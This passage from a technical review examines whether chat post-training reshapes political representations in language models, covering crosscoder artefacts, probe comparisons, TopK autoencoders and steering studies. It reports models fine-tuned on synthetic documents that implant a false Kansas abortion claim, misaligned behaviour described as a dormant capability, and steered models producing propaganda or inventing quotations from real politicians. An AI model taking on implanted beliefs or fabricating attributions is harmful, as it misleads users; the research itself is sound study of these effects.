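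A chat model's political lean may also come from post-training data with no political content. Liu and colleagues had their partisan Llama models answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary task datasets, one of them school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. Those trained on Democratic-leaning models' answers agreed with Democrats more than those trained on Republican-leaning models' answers, even when the smaller models were from a different model family. Leans associated with education and religion spread in the same way.

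Neither study shows that this happened in commercial chat models. Bhatia and colleagues set pretraining aside, and Liu and colleagues had no usable baseline, because their base models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions before training. The experiments make it plausible that post-training data caused the leftward shift in survey answers, but they don't identify the data responsible or the change inside the model.

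### How a crosscoder identifies a chat-specific latent

To look for new structure directly, researchers can compare activations with a crosscoder. The usual test for a chat-specific latent compares the lengths of its directions in the base model (dᴮ) and the chat model (dᶜ):

Δ = ½ [ 1 + ( ‖dᶜ‖ − ‖dᴮ‖ ) / max( ‖dᶜ‖, ‖dᴮ‖ ) ]

A latent with Δ above 0.9 counts as chat-only, one between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, and one below 0.1 as base-only. Early users of the method supposed that chat-only latents were concepts introduced by fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues found that many of them were artefacts of the loss function, which includes a penalty on every active latent:

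penalty = f ( ‖dᴮ‖ + ‖dᶜ‖ )

Suppose both models represent gun control, but the base model represents it more weakly. A short dᴮ would make the reconstruction of the base model's activations slightly more accurate, but it would also increase the penalty. If the increase outweighs the gain in accuracy, training shrinks dᴮ to zero, and gun control looks like a concept that only the chat model represents. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

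In the other artefact, latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses one latent for gun control in the chat model and different latents for it in the base model. Two single-model latents can incur the same penalty as one shared latent, so the penalty does not favor merging them. In some cases, a chat-only and a base-only latent pointed in exactly the same direction.

They detect both problems by measuring how well a chat-only latent can reconstruct the base model's activations. For each latent, they find the multiplier βᴮ that minimises

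Σ ‖ β f dᶜ − hᴮ ‖²

and a corresponding βᶜ for the chat model. A ratio βᴮ/βᶜ near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. They also compute this ratio separately for what the crosscoder reconstructs and what it misses, which shows which artefact is responsible. They applied the test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and most of the 3,176 chat-only latents from the original type of crosscoder failed it.

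BatchTopK fixes this by removing the penalty on length. During training, the crosscoder keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero. Training therefore no longer pushes it to shrink useful directions, and the limit on active latents discourages using two for one concept. Most of the latents identified as chat-only this way were indeed specific to the chat model.

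Changing the penalty may not remove other artefacts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes work in which model-exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of the exclusive latents responded to several unrelated things. The same gap appeared in a toy model with 700 known factors and 1,024 latents, but not in one with 450 factors and 4,096 latents. A shared latent helps reconstruct both models, so an exclusive latent has to be active more often to be equally useful. An apparently new political latent could therefore be a mixture of subjects that a larger dictionary would separate.

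### What is new in the chat version of Gemma

The chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues found with BatchTopK are easy to interpret, and most of their examples concern how an assistant should handle a request. Several activate on requests the model refuses, including one for harmful instructions and another for prompts that express stereotypes. One activates when the user states something false, and another activates on personal questions. The activation of the latter is 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Others track jokes, requests for a summary and the desired length of an answer. About 40% of the chat-only latents activate mainly on the special tokens that separate the user's turns from the assistant's.

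None of these examples concerns party or ideology. The researchers studied only one layer of a small model and did not test political prompts separately, so political latents could still exist there. But the examples fit the view that post-training creates new structure for refusal, as does the finding that the refusal direction from base Llama 3.1 8B barely works in the chat version. They also suggest how a model might become politically neutral without a new left–right axis. "What do you think about abortion?" is both a personal and a political question, so it could activate the latent for personal questions and lead to a reserved answer.

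To test whether the latents affect the text, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from those of the unaltered chat model. Near the start of a response, the half of the selected latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed only 6%. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captured, so a political difference could be missing from its dictionary entirely.

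Even a clear political chat-only latent would not settle whether post-training creates new political structure. Minder and colleagues warn that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an existing one that has become active on different inputs. For example, a base model might have a direction for personal questions that is active in fictional dialogue, and chat training might make it active whenever a user addresses the assistant. The crosscoder could list this direction as chat-only, although the reweighting view would describe the change better. Minder and colleagues also found that activations were larger in the chat model, even for shared concepts, which is a change in strength rather than structure.

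### A method for small changes

Crosscoders have more trouble with narrow fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour on one subject and leaves most activations as they were. Small changes contribute little to the reconstruction error, so the dictionary fills up with concepts that both models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by training the crosscoder on the difference between the models as well. If N is a set of latents reserved for differences, the added loss is

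‖ ( h_after − h_before ) − Σ_{i∈N} fᵢ ( dᵢ_after − dᵢ_before ) ‖²

They also include texts that each of the two models generated in response to ordinary prompts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to detect.

In tests on ten fine-tuned models with known changes, the method found latents that controlled the new behaviour in all ten. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared latents did so in six. When the method was used to compare two identical copies of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, every latent was almost equally strong in both, so it doesn't seem to find differences where none exist.

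One of the ten cases involves a political subject. It uses a Llama chat model fine-tuned on synthetic documents that falsely claim, among other things, that voters approved a Kansas abortion amendment. The Delta-Crosscoder found a latent that was most active on words such as "abortion", "Kansas", "majority" and "turnout". Adding its direction made the model bring up the amendment in response to unrelated prompts, and subtracting it suppressed the false claims.

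The direction also worked in the model before fine-tuning. That model normally rejected the false claim but endorsed it when steered. Its later layers could already turn the direction into text, so fine-tuning could hardly have built all the machinery for using it. Fine-tuning seems instead to have changed when the direction is active. Kassem and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about misaligned behaviour, which they describe as a capability that was present but normally inactive. As with persona vectors, however, successful steering doesn't prove that the earlier model had an identical direction of its own.

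The Kansas latent encodes an implanted claim about one vote, not a position on the left–right axis. Both models compared were already chat models, so the result is only an analogy for what happens when a base model is turned into a chat model.

### Political latents found by model diffing

Diffing has found clearly ideological latents in ordinary chat models, but the comparisons were between different model families. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen 3 8B. They reserved some latents for each model in advance and let the models share only the rest.

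One Qwen latent represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's direction produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Narrower latents concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. One Llama latent represented American exceptionalism, and steering with it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. Steering with either the Communist Party direction or the American exceptionalism direction had almost no effect in the other model. The Communist Party latent appeared in every training run of the crosscoder, and the American one appeared in four out of five.

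These latents show that chat models can have political directions with no direct counterpart in another model, but they don't show that post-training created those directions. Qwen and Llama differ in their pretraining text as well as their post-training data, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the latents came from. They also note that "exclusive" describes a representation, not knowledge of a concept. Llama may well contain information about Communist Party positions in a form that does not match Qwen's direction.

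Applying the same method to a base model and its fine-tuned version would address the question of origin. Jiralerspong and Bricken tried this in preliminary experiments but encountered "mirror features", a problem that earlier crosscoder studies had also reported. They leave the cause for future work.

Tam's analysis of five policy features in Llama 3.1 8B comes closest to a political comparison between a base model and its own chat version. The five include the anti-Biden and voting-rights features, one for Republican messages on crime and inflation, and one for Democratic advocacy on abortion and guns. On her 84 prompts, all five were active only in the base model, whereas chat-specific political structure would appear as features active only in the chat model.

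Her method could have missed chat-specific features. She trained the sparse autoencoder on congressional tweets, which contain politicians' arguments but no examples of an assistant answering a political question. If chat training had created a feature for that situation, it might never have been active on the tweets, and the autoencoder would then have been unlikely to learn it.

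## Whether a political direction found in one model can be read in the other

Tam learned her autoencoder and partisan axis from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, then used them to read the base version as well. That works only if the two models share a political direction, which is also the first question the three views disagree on. The new-structure view predicts that they do not, while the reweighting and changed-expression views predict that they do.

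To check whether a political direction found in one model can be read in the other, researchers can measure the angle between probes trained separately on each model, apply a probe trained on one model to the other, compare how widely scores spread on a shared axis, or steer one model with a vector from the other. Each test can mislead on its own, so a convincing comparison needs several.

### The angle between two probes

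The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles:

cos(wᴮ, wᶜ) = (wᴮ · wᶜ) / (‖wᴮ‖ ‖wᶜ‖)

Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and their cosine similarity has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained sparse autoencoders on base Llama 3.1 8B, placed 32,768 random directions in a space of this size, and the most similar pair had a similarity of 0.09. A similarity of 0.3 between a base and a chat probe would be far above chance, even though the probes would be more than 70 degrees apart. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so a probe for an unrelated label, such as the language of a text, would be a more realistic lower baseline than random directions.

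An upper baseline is just as necessary, because even two probes trained on different samples from the same model won't match exactly. From layer 14 onwards, Tam found similarities close to or above 0.90 between the probes from her five cross-validation folds. But any two of those probes shared three quarters of their training tweets, so probes trained on separate halves of the data would probably agree less.

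Suppose rᴮ and rᶜ are the similarities between half-sample probes within the base and the chat model. If the sampling errors are independent, the similarity of the underlying directions is roughly

cos(wᴮ, wᶜ) / √(rᴮ rᶜ)

With rᴮ = 0.8 and rᶜ = 0.9, a measured similarity of 0.60 becomes about 0.71. The base and chat probes should be fitted on different halves of the tweets, because accidental patterns in a shared sample would push both probes the same way and make them look more similar than they are.

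### Two accurate probes at a wide angle

Even after this correction, the similarity can be low even if the political content has not moved. Suppose two coordinates carry information about party, for example one through a text's vocabulary and the other through its subject. In both models, left-leaning texts average (−1, −1) and right-leaning texts average (+1, +1). Everything else about a text adds independent, normally distributed noise to each coordinate. In the base model, the noise has a standard deviation of 1/3 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second. In the chat model, these two values are swapped.

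Because both coordinates depend on party, they are correlated across texts (r = 0.67), and a probe could rely on either. The best linear probe weights each coordinate by the difference between the party averages divided by the variance of the noise, which gives

wᴮ ∝ (9, 1) and wᶜ ∝ (1, 9)

The similarity of these directions is 18/82, or 0.22, yet each probe is almost perfect in its own model and works fairly well in the other. The table also shows the standard deviation of scores among texts from the same side, with both probes scaled to length 1.

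| Measure | Base model's probe | Chat model's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the base model | 99.9% | 87% |
| Accuracy in the chat model | 87% | 99.9% |
| Same-side spread in the base model | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Same-side spread in the chat model | 0.99 | 0.35 |

The political content is identical in the two models, and only the unrelated variation around it has changed. Subtracting the average left-leaning activation from the average right-leaning one would show this, because the result is (2, 2) in both models. But this method ignores the unrelated variation, and in the chat version of Llama it separated the parties much less well than the trained probe did. A careful comparison would therefore report the angle for both the difference between averages and the probe direction.

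Directions that differ in angle can also have similar effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found separate directions for several kinds of refusal and non-compliance, but steering along any of them made the model refuse more often, including on harmless prompts. This result concerns refusal, not politics, but it is another reason to test what directions do when their cosine similarity is low.

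### Moving a probe and moving a steering vector

If a probe trained on one model also works in another, its direction carries the relevant information in both. Its accuracy should be compared with that of a probe trained on the target model. Du and colleagues trained a truthfulness probe on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. It classified 81.1% of statements about cities correctly in the base model and 95.9% in the chat version, where it matched the chat model's own probe. Accuracy was higher in the chat model because that model separated true and false statements more cleanly, so a good transfer score doesn't show that nothing has changed between the models.

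A failed transfer is also ambiguous, since the signal could have disappeared or just rotated. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) suggests a way to tell these apart. Model stitching learns a simple map from one model's activations to the other's, here using ordinary text without party labels:

hᶜ ≈ A hᴮ + c

If a linear map approximates chat activations from base activations, hᶜ ≈ Ahᴮ + c, then a chat probe w corresponds to the direction Aᵀw in the base model, because w · hᶜ ≈ (Aᵀw) · hᴮ + w · c. If w fails on base activations but Aᵀw succeeds, the base model already represented the political information along a different direction. If both fail, the base model may lack the information, or a linear map may be too simple to recover it.

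Steering tests whether later layers can use a direction from the other model. If that vector is at an angle θ to the target model's own direction, adding it with strength α moves the activation only α cos θ along the target's direction. At a cosine similarity of 0.3, steering about 3.3 times as strongly can make up for the mismatch. A useful test would therefore check whether each vector works and compare the strengths they need to produce the same effect.

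Tam's steering experiment ran a similar test for politics. Steering the base model with features learned from the chat model moved its text to the expected political side, which is good evidence that those directions have political meaning in the base model too. As with persona vectors, this doesn't show that the base model's own directions are the same. Tam also steered along the whole partisan axis, but her published text examples all come from steering single features.

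### Scores on the chat model's axis

Tam warns about the base model's scores but still compares the two models' spreads on the chat model's axis. The worked example shows how this choice can bias the comparison toward one model. On the chat probe's axis, same-side scores spread nearly three times as widely in the base model as in the chat model, although the parties are equally far apart in both. On the base probe's axis, the chat model has the wider spread. Training a probe tends to select directions along which unrelated variation is small in that model, but the variation along those directions can be larger in another model.

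Her tweet scores suggest that something similar happened. Republican tweets averaged 0.080 in the chat model, with a standard deviation of 0.097. The base model's score for "The Heritage Foundation promotes", an opening about a conservative think tank, was 1.253, about 12 standard deviations above that average. The opening can hardly be that much more Republican than the tweets of Republican politicians, so the base model's spread looks inflated. The chat model's scores on the 84 prompts had a standard deviation of 0.07, which looks ordinary next to the 0.073 among Democratic tweets.

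This comparison assumes that the tweet and prompt scores are on the same scale, which is uncertain. Tam describes the autoencoder's constant vector as the centre of the tweets, so its score should fall between the two parties' averages, −0.086 and 0.080, but she gives it as 0.114. She may have centred one set of scores and not the other, but a shift of that size would still leave the Heritage prompt more than 10 standard deviations above the average Republican tweet.

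About two thirds of the base model's range lies between its average score, 0.101, and its score for the Heritage prompt. Without that prompt, the standard deviation falls from 0.235 to about 0.20. Also removing the two very low scores that Tam quotes, for the American Civil Liberties Union (−0.500) and abortion access (−0.486), lowers it to about 0.18. This is still roughly two and a half times the chat model's standard deviation, so outliers explain only part of the difference in spread.

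These three prompts are also Tam's best evidence that the axis has political meaning in the base model. The Heritage opening scored far to the right and the other two to the left, and the base model's continuations took the matching sides. She calls the correlation strong but accepts that it cannot replace a base-model probe. Three extreme cases can support the idea that the axis partly transfers, but they cannot show whether the smaller differences among the other 81 prompts are political. A rotated signal that still overlapped with the chat axis would probably also put these three prompts at the ends.

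### The token at which the score was read

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam trained the probe on the activation at each tweet's last token. *The Neutral Mask* does not specify the token position for its 84 prompts or whether the chat model received them in its chat format, and it does not link to any code. Llama's chat format adds a header for the assistant's turn after the user's message. If Tam used that format and read the last token, the chat model's score would have come from the same header token on every prompt, while the base model's would have come from the prompt's last word, such as "be", "would" or "promotes".

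The chat model's answers suggest that Tam did use the format, at least when generating text. Given "Medicare for All would", the model started a new sentence, "Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform". In the earlier study, the same chat model continued the same words, for example with "be a step back for patient care" after Tam removed the partisan component. That text came from an altered model, so the comparison is imperfect, but removing one direction would not obviously turn a reply into a continuation. Tam could still have used a different format when scoring the prompts.

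Identical final tokens could shrink the spread by themselves. Different final words add variation to the residual stream that a repeated header does not. If this variation had a standard deviation of about 0.22 and was independent of the rest, it would account for the whole difference between the two models:

√(0.07² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.23

The number of distinct features could fall for the same reason. Features that respond to particular words would differ between prompts in the base model, while the same header features would fill many of the 64 places on every prompt in the chat model. Feature 32143, which Tam links to formal writing, had activations between 0.9 and 1.6 on subjects as different as abortion and evolution. A feature that responds to the start of an assistant's reply would also be active across such different subjects.

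A chat model's predictions can depend heavily on formatting tokens, as Minder and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. They ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's activations, keeping the chat model's own activations only at the formatting tokens. This brought the predictions at least as close to the normal chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of their selected latents to the base activations did. A comparison that uses formatting tokens in only one model may therefore mix the effect of the format with the effect of training.

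People use chat models in the chat format, so Tam's comparison could be justified as a description of the two models in use, but not as evidence that post-training compressed the partisan signal, because the prompt format differed too. Running both models on the plain sentence openings would separate the effect of post-training from the effect of the format. Giving both models the chat format would also do this, although the base model might respond to it unpredictably.

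### What a zero means in a TopK autoencoder

The zeros that Tam found for the policy features are weaker evidence than they seem, because her autoencoder is of the TopK type. It computes

z = TopK( W(h − b) + c )

where W and c are learned, and b is the constant vector that the decoder later adds back. The TopK step keeps the 64 largest values and sets the rest to zero. A feature in 65th place gets exactly the same zero as one that has nothing to do with the prompt.

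Suppose an abortion feature has a value of 0.4 in both models before the TopK step, which keeps the 64 largest values and sets the rest to zero. If the 64th-largest value is 0.3 in the base model and 0.5 in the chat model, the feature is active in the base model and zero in the chat model, although its strength hasn't changed. Stronger features for layout and formal tone could have pushed it out of the chat model's top 64. Recording the values before the TopK step would show whether this happened and would take little effort.

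The features are also less political in the base model than their labels suggest. The feature for social justice advocacy was active on six prompts. Some were about abortion, the American Civil Liberties Union and Planned Parenthood, but others were about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car. Losing this feature on the last three would be weak evidence about partisanship.

The dictionary came only from congressional tweets, which is another reason for caution. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* shows that autoencoders trained on web text could not rebuild the refusal direction of a small Qwen chat model from a few interpretable features, which means that the relevant concepts were missing or split across many features. Training on chat data improved both the reconstruction and the steering. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, features for whether a question can be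 answered transferred inconsistently to new kinds of text. If a short, neutral opening about abortion activates different features from a politician's tweet about abortion, zeros on the tweet features do not show that the chat model has stopped representing the issue.

### How well autoencoders transfer between base and chat models

Tam also assumes that an autoencoder trained on the chat model can read the base model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested transfer in both directions in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. It worked well for Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, except on a small number of tokens with unusually large activations, many of them start-of-text markers and line breaks. It failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual. In Mistral, transfer was weaker in the direction Tam used. The chat-trained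 autoencoder explained about 53% of the variance in the base model's activations, compared with 68% for the base model's own autoencoder. The base-trained autoencoder explained 61% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for the chat model's own.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the evidence covers only transfer from base to chat. *Llama Scope* tested its base-trained autoencoders on the chat version with about 4,000 real conversations and found no significant loss of quality except at the last layer. Replacing the activations at layer 15 with their reconstructions increased the prediction loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model. The paper warns that the smaller increase may only mean that chat text is easier to predict from imperfect activations. The largest example of this kind of transfer is in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which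 applied an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the base version of GPT-4o, to the model's post-trained versions.

Good average reconstruction suggests that the two models represent most things in similar ways, but it is little evidence about any one concept. If partisanship accounted for 1% of the variance in the activations, losing it completely would barely change the average. For example, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that base-trained and chat-trained autoencoders for Gemma had similar prediction losses, but the base-trained ones reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.98 for the chat-trained ones.

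*Gemma Scope* (2024) suggests, explicitly as speculation, that this pattern arises because fine-tuning may mostly reweight existing features and add a few chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in six pairs of models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They ran both models in each pair on identical web text, which avoided the formatting problem. On roughly 13–17% of tokens, the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. Even on those tokens, the autoencoder trained on the base model reconstructed the chat model's activation with less error than substituting the base model's activation did.

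Galichin and colleagues measured the overlap on those tokens as the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either, and found values from 0.1 to 0.5. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features are active. In *The Neutral Mask*, the two models shared an average of 18 of each model's 64 active features, which is 18/110 on this measure, or 0.16. Tam's prompts therefore produced an overlap near the bottom of a range that Galichin and colleagues obtained only after selecting tokens with unusually different activations. Tam used a different autoencoder, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect a low overlap if her two models were also processing different final tokens.

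The same study is relevant to what should count as a new direction. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers took a dictionary of features trained on the base model and chose the 64 that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model, then the 64 that responded most in the base model. Only five features were in both groups. Removing a direction built from the chat model's group reduced the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's group reduced it only to about 70%. The features needed for refusal seem to have been in the base model's dictionary already, but active on other inputs. The evidence is incomplete, because the reconstructed direction had a similarity of only 0.51 with the true one, and a dictionary of 65,536 directions can approximate many vectors that the base model never uses.

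If politics works in the same way, instruction tuning could change a probe's direction without adding new features. Suppose two perpendicular features, d₁ for economic policy and d₂ for social issues, both help to separate the parties. A base probe of 3d₁ + d₂ and a chat probe of d₁ + 3d₂ would have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The chat probe would look like a new axis, even though tuning had only reweighted the two existing features. Low similarity between political probes would support the view that tuning creates new structure only if the chat direction could not be built from political features that the base model already uses.

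### Compression as a change in representation or in expression

Taken at face value, the inactive policy features show a change in the activations at layer 18, as does the narrower range of scores. Both therefore favour reweighting over a change in the readout alone.

Tam could reasonably reply that the activation at the last token of a prompt reflects what the model has read and also prepares what it will write next. The base model is about to continue in a partisan voice and the chat model is about to give a balanced summary, so their scores could differ even if they understood the prompt the same way. The compression would then be an early sign that the model's expression had changed. The probe's success on tweets supports this reply because it shows that the chat model still distinguishes partisan text when reading it.

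Tam's reply leaves intact the claim that post-training preserved information about party, but it changes where the proposed break occurs. If the activation at layer 18 already reflects a balanced answer, some of the change must happen in the first 18 layers, not only between the partisan direction and the output. Scores at earlier tokens could help decide between the two readings. At "Foundation" in the Heritage prompt, both models are processing the same word and neither has reached the end of the opening. If their scores matched there and differed only at the end of the opening, that would support Tam's reply. If the chat model's score were already much smaller at "Foundation", on an axis that worked in both models, the reweighting view would explain it better.

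## Whether the chat model's political representation still affects its text

The reweighting and changed-expression views differ on whether the political direction affects text as strongly through the chat model's later layers as through the base model's. Researchers usually test this by steering, but most political steering studies have used only chat models. These studies can show that the direction still affects a chat model's text, but not whether the effect was stronger before post-training.

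### Attention heads that track ideology

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for political information in attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They studied Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on Llama 2, and the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They measured ideology with DW-NOMINATE, which political scientists calculate from roll-call votes. It places legislators who vote alike close together on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

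The researchers asked each model for a statement by each of 552 politicians, nearly all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress. They recorded the activation of every head just before the model gave the statement, then fitted a separate linear probe to each head. On politicians left out of the fitting, the best head's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores in all three models. Averaging the 32 best heads raised the correlation to between 0.86 and 0.89. Probes trained on randomly shuffled scores reached only about 0.15.

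Much of this accuracy could come from separating the two parties. Democrats and Republicans barely overlap on DW-NOMINATE, so a probe that separated them perfectly but ordered the members of each party at random would reach a correlation of about 0.75. The observed values suggest that the heads also capture some of the differences within parties. Without further training, the probes also predicted the slant of 400 news outlets, as rated by Ad Fontes Media, with correlations of 0.80 in Llama 2, 0.76 in Mistral and 0.72 in Vicuna.

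Kim and colleagues then steered the most predictive heads along their probe directions while the models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues. GPT-4o rated the slant of each essay on a seven-point scale, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with the average of ten human raters. When the researchers steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.61 in Llama 2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. Steering strength therefore accounted for about 37% of the variation in rated slant in Llama 2 and about 15% in the other two. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion, and less well on free speech and trust in science.

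Steering early-to-middle layers changed the text's political slant, but steering middle-to-last layers had almost no effect. The attention head that best predicted ideology in Vicuna was in layer 24 of 32, so a head can predict ideology well without having much influence on the text. If Kim and colleagues had tested only a chat model's later layers, they might have concluded that post-training had stopped the political representation from affecting the text, but base models could show the same pattern.

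The essay prompt started each answer for the model with words ending in "I believe that". This skips the point at which a chat model would normally either give one opinion or list several. The experiment therefore shows that the heads affect which opinion the model gives once it has begun to give one.

### Steering along the whole partisan direction

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam steered the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B along the whole partisan direction in the residual stream. She steered at layer 18 because the probe already worked well there and the 14 remaining layers could carry the change into the text. Her 150 prompts covered subjects the parties disagree on, and each steering vector was 15–30% as long as the activation.

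Some completions reversed their stance. "Medicare for All would" continued with a promise of fairer and more effective health care for all Americans after a leftward push, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a rightward push. On other prompts, the stance stayed the same but the register changed. Both pushes produced opposition to repealing Obamacare, but the leftward text quoted a Democratic senator while the rightward text cited medical associations.

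The model also attributed invented statements to real people, usually from the matching political camp. The rightward text on Medicare for All, which came from the weakest push in the experiment, quoted the Republican congressman Mo Brooks on the size of a tax increase. Tam could not trace the quotations to anything their supposed speakers had said.

The pushes changed some answers to questions with no explicit political content. When asked where in the United States to move, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle after a leftward push, and cheaper cities such as Oklahoma City and Omaha after a rightward push. Its advice about cars and home energy was much the same after either push.

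The effect did not always go in the expected direction. The leftward push produced a warning against enlarging the Supreme Court, attributed to Barack Obama, while the rightward push produced a claim that a larger court would be constitutional. In her later study, Tam acknowledges that amplification sometimes produced the opposite of the expected lean. She does not say how often, and her published examples do not include the unsteered completions, so readers cannot tell how far each push moved the text.

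With the partisan direction removed, the model gave a plain description of Bernie Sanders and a balanced account of raising the minimum wage, but it still called Medicare for All a step back for patient care. Tam suggests this may be because the lean is spread across the model's weights, partisanship occupies more than one dimension, or later layers rebuild the signal.

Many of the completions read more like web pages than an assistant's answers. When asked what the American Dream means today, the model described a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates after one push and an episode of a conservative podcast after the other. This is further evidence that Tam used plain text here and the chat format in *The Neutral Mask*. The change in format could explain part of the difference between her two sets of results, separately from any difference in the pushes.

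### One feature or the whole direction

In *The Neutral Mask*, pushing on single policy features changed the base model's text but left the chat model's text balanced. Comparing those pushes with the ones along the whole direction requires a common unit. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends stating a push as a share of the activation's length, or norm, because a push of fixed size disturbs a model with shorter activations more. Activations also get longer with depth in a network, according to *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), so the effect of a fixed push also depends on the layer.

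Tam does not give the typical norm at layer 18. A rough value follows from *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning that matched pushes across models by relative size. It treated a push of 60 in a Qwen model, whose activations had a norm of about 430, as equivalent to a push of 2 in a Llama model. The Llama norm would then be

2 × 430 / 60 ≈ 14

The shares of the norm and all the figures in the last row of the table are estimates based on a norm of 14. The true norm at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B could be noticeably higher or lower. The effect on the score comes from Tam's own figures, in which a push of 6 along the whole direction changed the score by 12, or 2 per unit.

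| Push at layer 18 | Length of push | Share of norm | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Biden feature | 3 or 6 | 21% or 43% | 0.73 or 1.46 |
| Progressive feature | 3 or 6 | 21% or 43% | −0.64 or −1.28 |
| Whole direction, fixed strengths | 3 or 6 | 21% or 43% | 6 or 12 |
| Whole direction, 15–30% of the norm | 2.1 to 4.2 | 15% to 30% | 4.2 to 8.4 |

At strength 6, the single-feature pushes were probably longer than any push in *The Amplifying Mirror*, but most of that length was at right angles to the partisan direction. Even the weakest push along the whole direction would have changed the score almost three times as much as the strongest push along the anti-Biden feature. It would still have changed the score more if the activation's norm were anything above about 5, so this comparison does not depend much on the estimate of 14. To change the score as much as that weakest push,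 the anti-Biden push would have to be about 17 units long, which is longer than the activation itself and would probably make the text incoherent.

This explains how one experiment could change the chat model's text while the other did not. The single-feature result is still informative, however. A change of 1.46 is nearly nine times the distance between the average Democratic and Republican tweets. Tam's figures for feature 32143 imply that her steering scores may be on a scale almost three times larger than her other scores. Even after correcting for that, the change is more than three times the distance between the parties. If the chat model's later layers used the partisan score as readily as the base model's did, we might expect at least some change in its text.

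The whole-direction pushes, by contrast, are too large. With the same correction, even the weakest moves the activations about nine times the distance between the parties, so the resulting activations are unlike those that ordinary text produces. Steering of this size shows that the direction can affect the text, but it doesn't show that differences in score between ordinary prompts affect it.

The estimate also suggests a fourth reason for the uneven results of removing the direction. The chat model's average score on the prompts in *The Neutral Mask* was 0.169, which corresponds to a component about 0.08 units long, or less than 1% of the activation's norm. If the 150 earlier prompts had similar scores, removing the component would hardly have altered the activation. Tam describes the pushes in one place as proportional to the activation's existing projection onto the direction, and in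 another as a share of the activation's full norm. The second description is more plausible, because a push of 30% of such a small component could hardly have reversed a stance.

### Why the scores moved equally in both models

Tam found equal score shifts in the two models, but these cannot show whether the chat model's political representation still affects its text. Each shift equals the strength of the push times the dot product of the feature and partisan directions, regardless of the activation before the push. A push of 6 along the anti-Biden feature would change the score of even a list of 4,096 random numbers by 1.46.

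The score at a later layer could differ between the models, because each would have processed the push differently. If a push at layer 18 still moved the political score at layer 25 in the base model but had faded by then in the chat model, the path would have weakened between those layers. If the score at layer 25 moved equally in both models and only the texts differed, the change would be after layer 25.

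### Steering that ends in refusal

Political steering can also change a chat model's text by making it refuse to answer, without changing its stance. In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) compared the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 126 political questions, each with two possible answers, one of them liberal. They used 874 similar questions to find the steering vectors.

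As the researchers steered the models further towards the conservative side, Gemma's answers became steadily more conservative and were always usable. Llama mostly responded by refusing more often. On average, it gave no usable answer in 5.5% to 10.5% of cases, depending on the steering method and on whether the prompt included an argument. Llama also refused more than Gemma when the researchers simply told the models to answer as a conservative, particularly on socially contentious subjects.

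Kabir and colleagues attribute these refusals to a lack of political features rather than to a safety rule. They applied sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 features to each model. The test questions activated 18,458 features in Gemma and 4,412 in Llama, and the average question activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. When the researchers removed 71 of Gemma's most politically relevant features, it refused more often on most subjects, which is consistent with a model refusing when it cannot represent the requested position.

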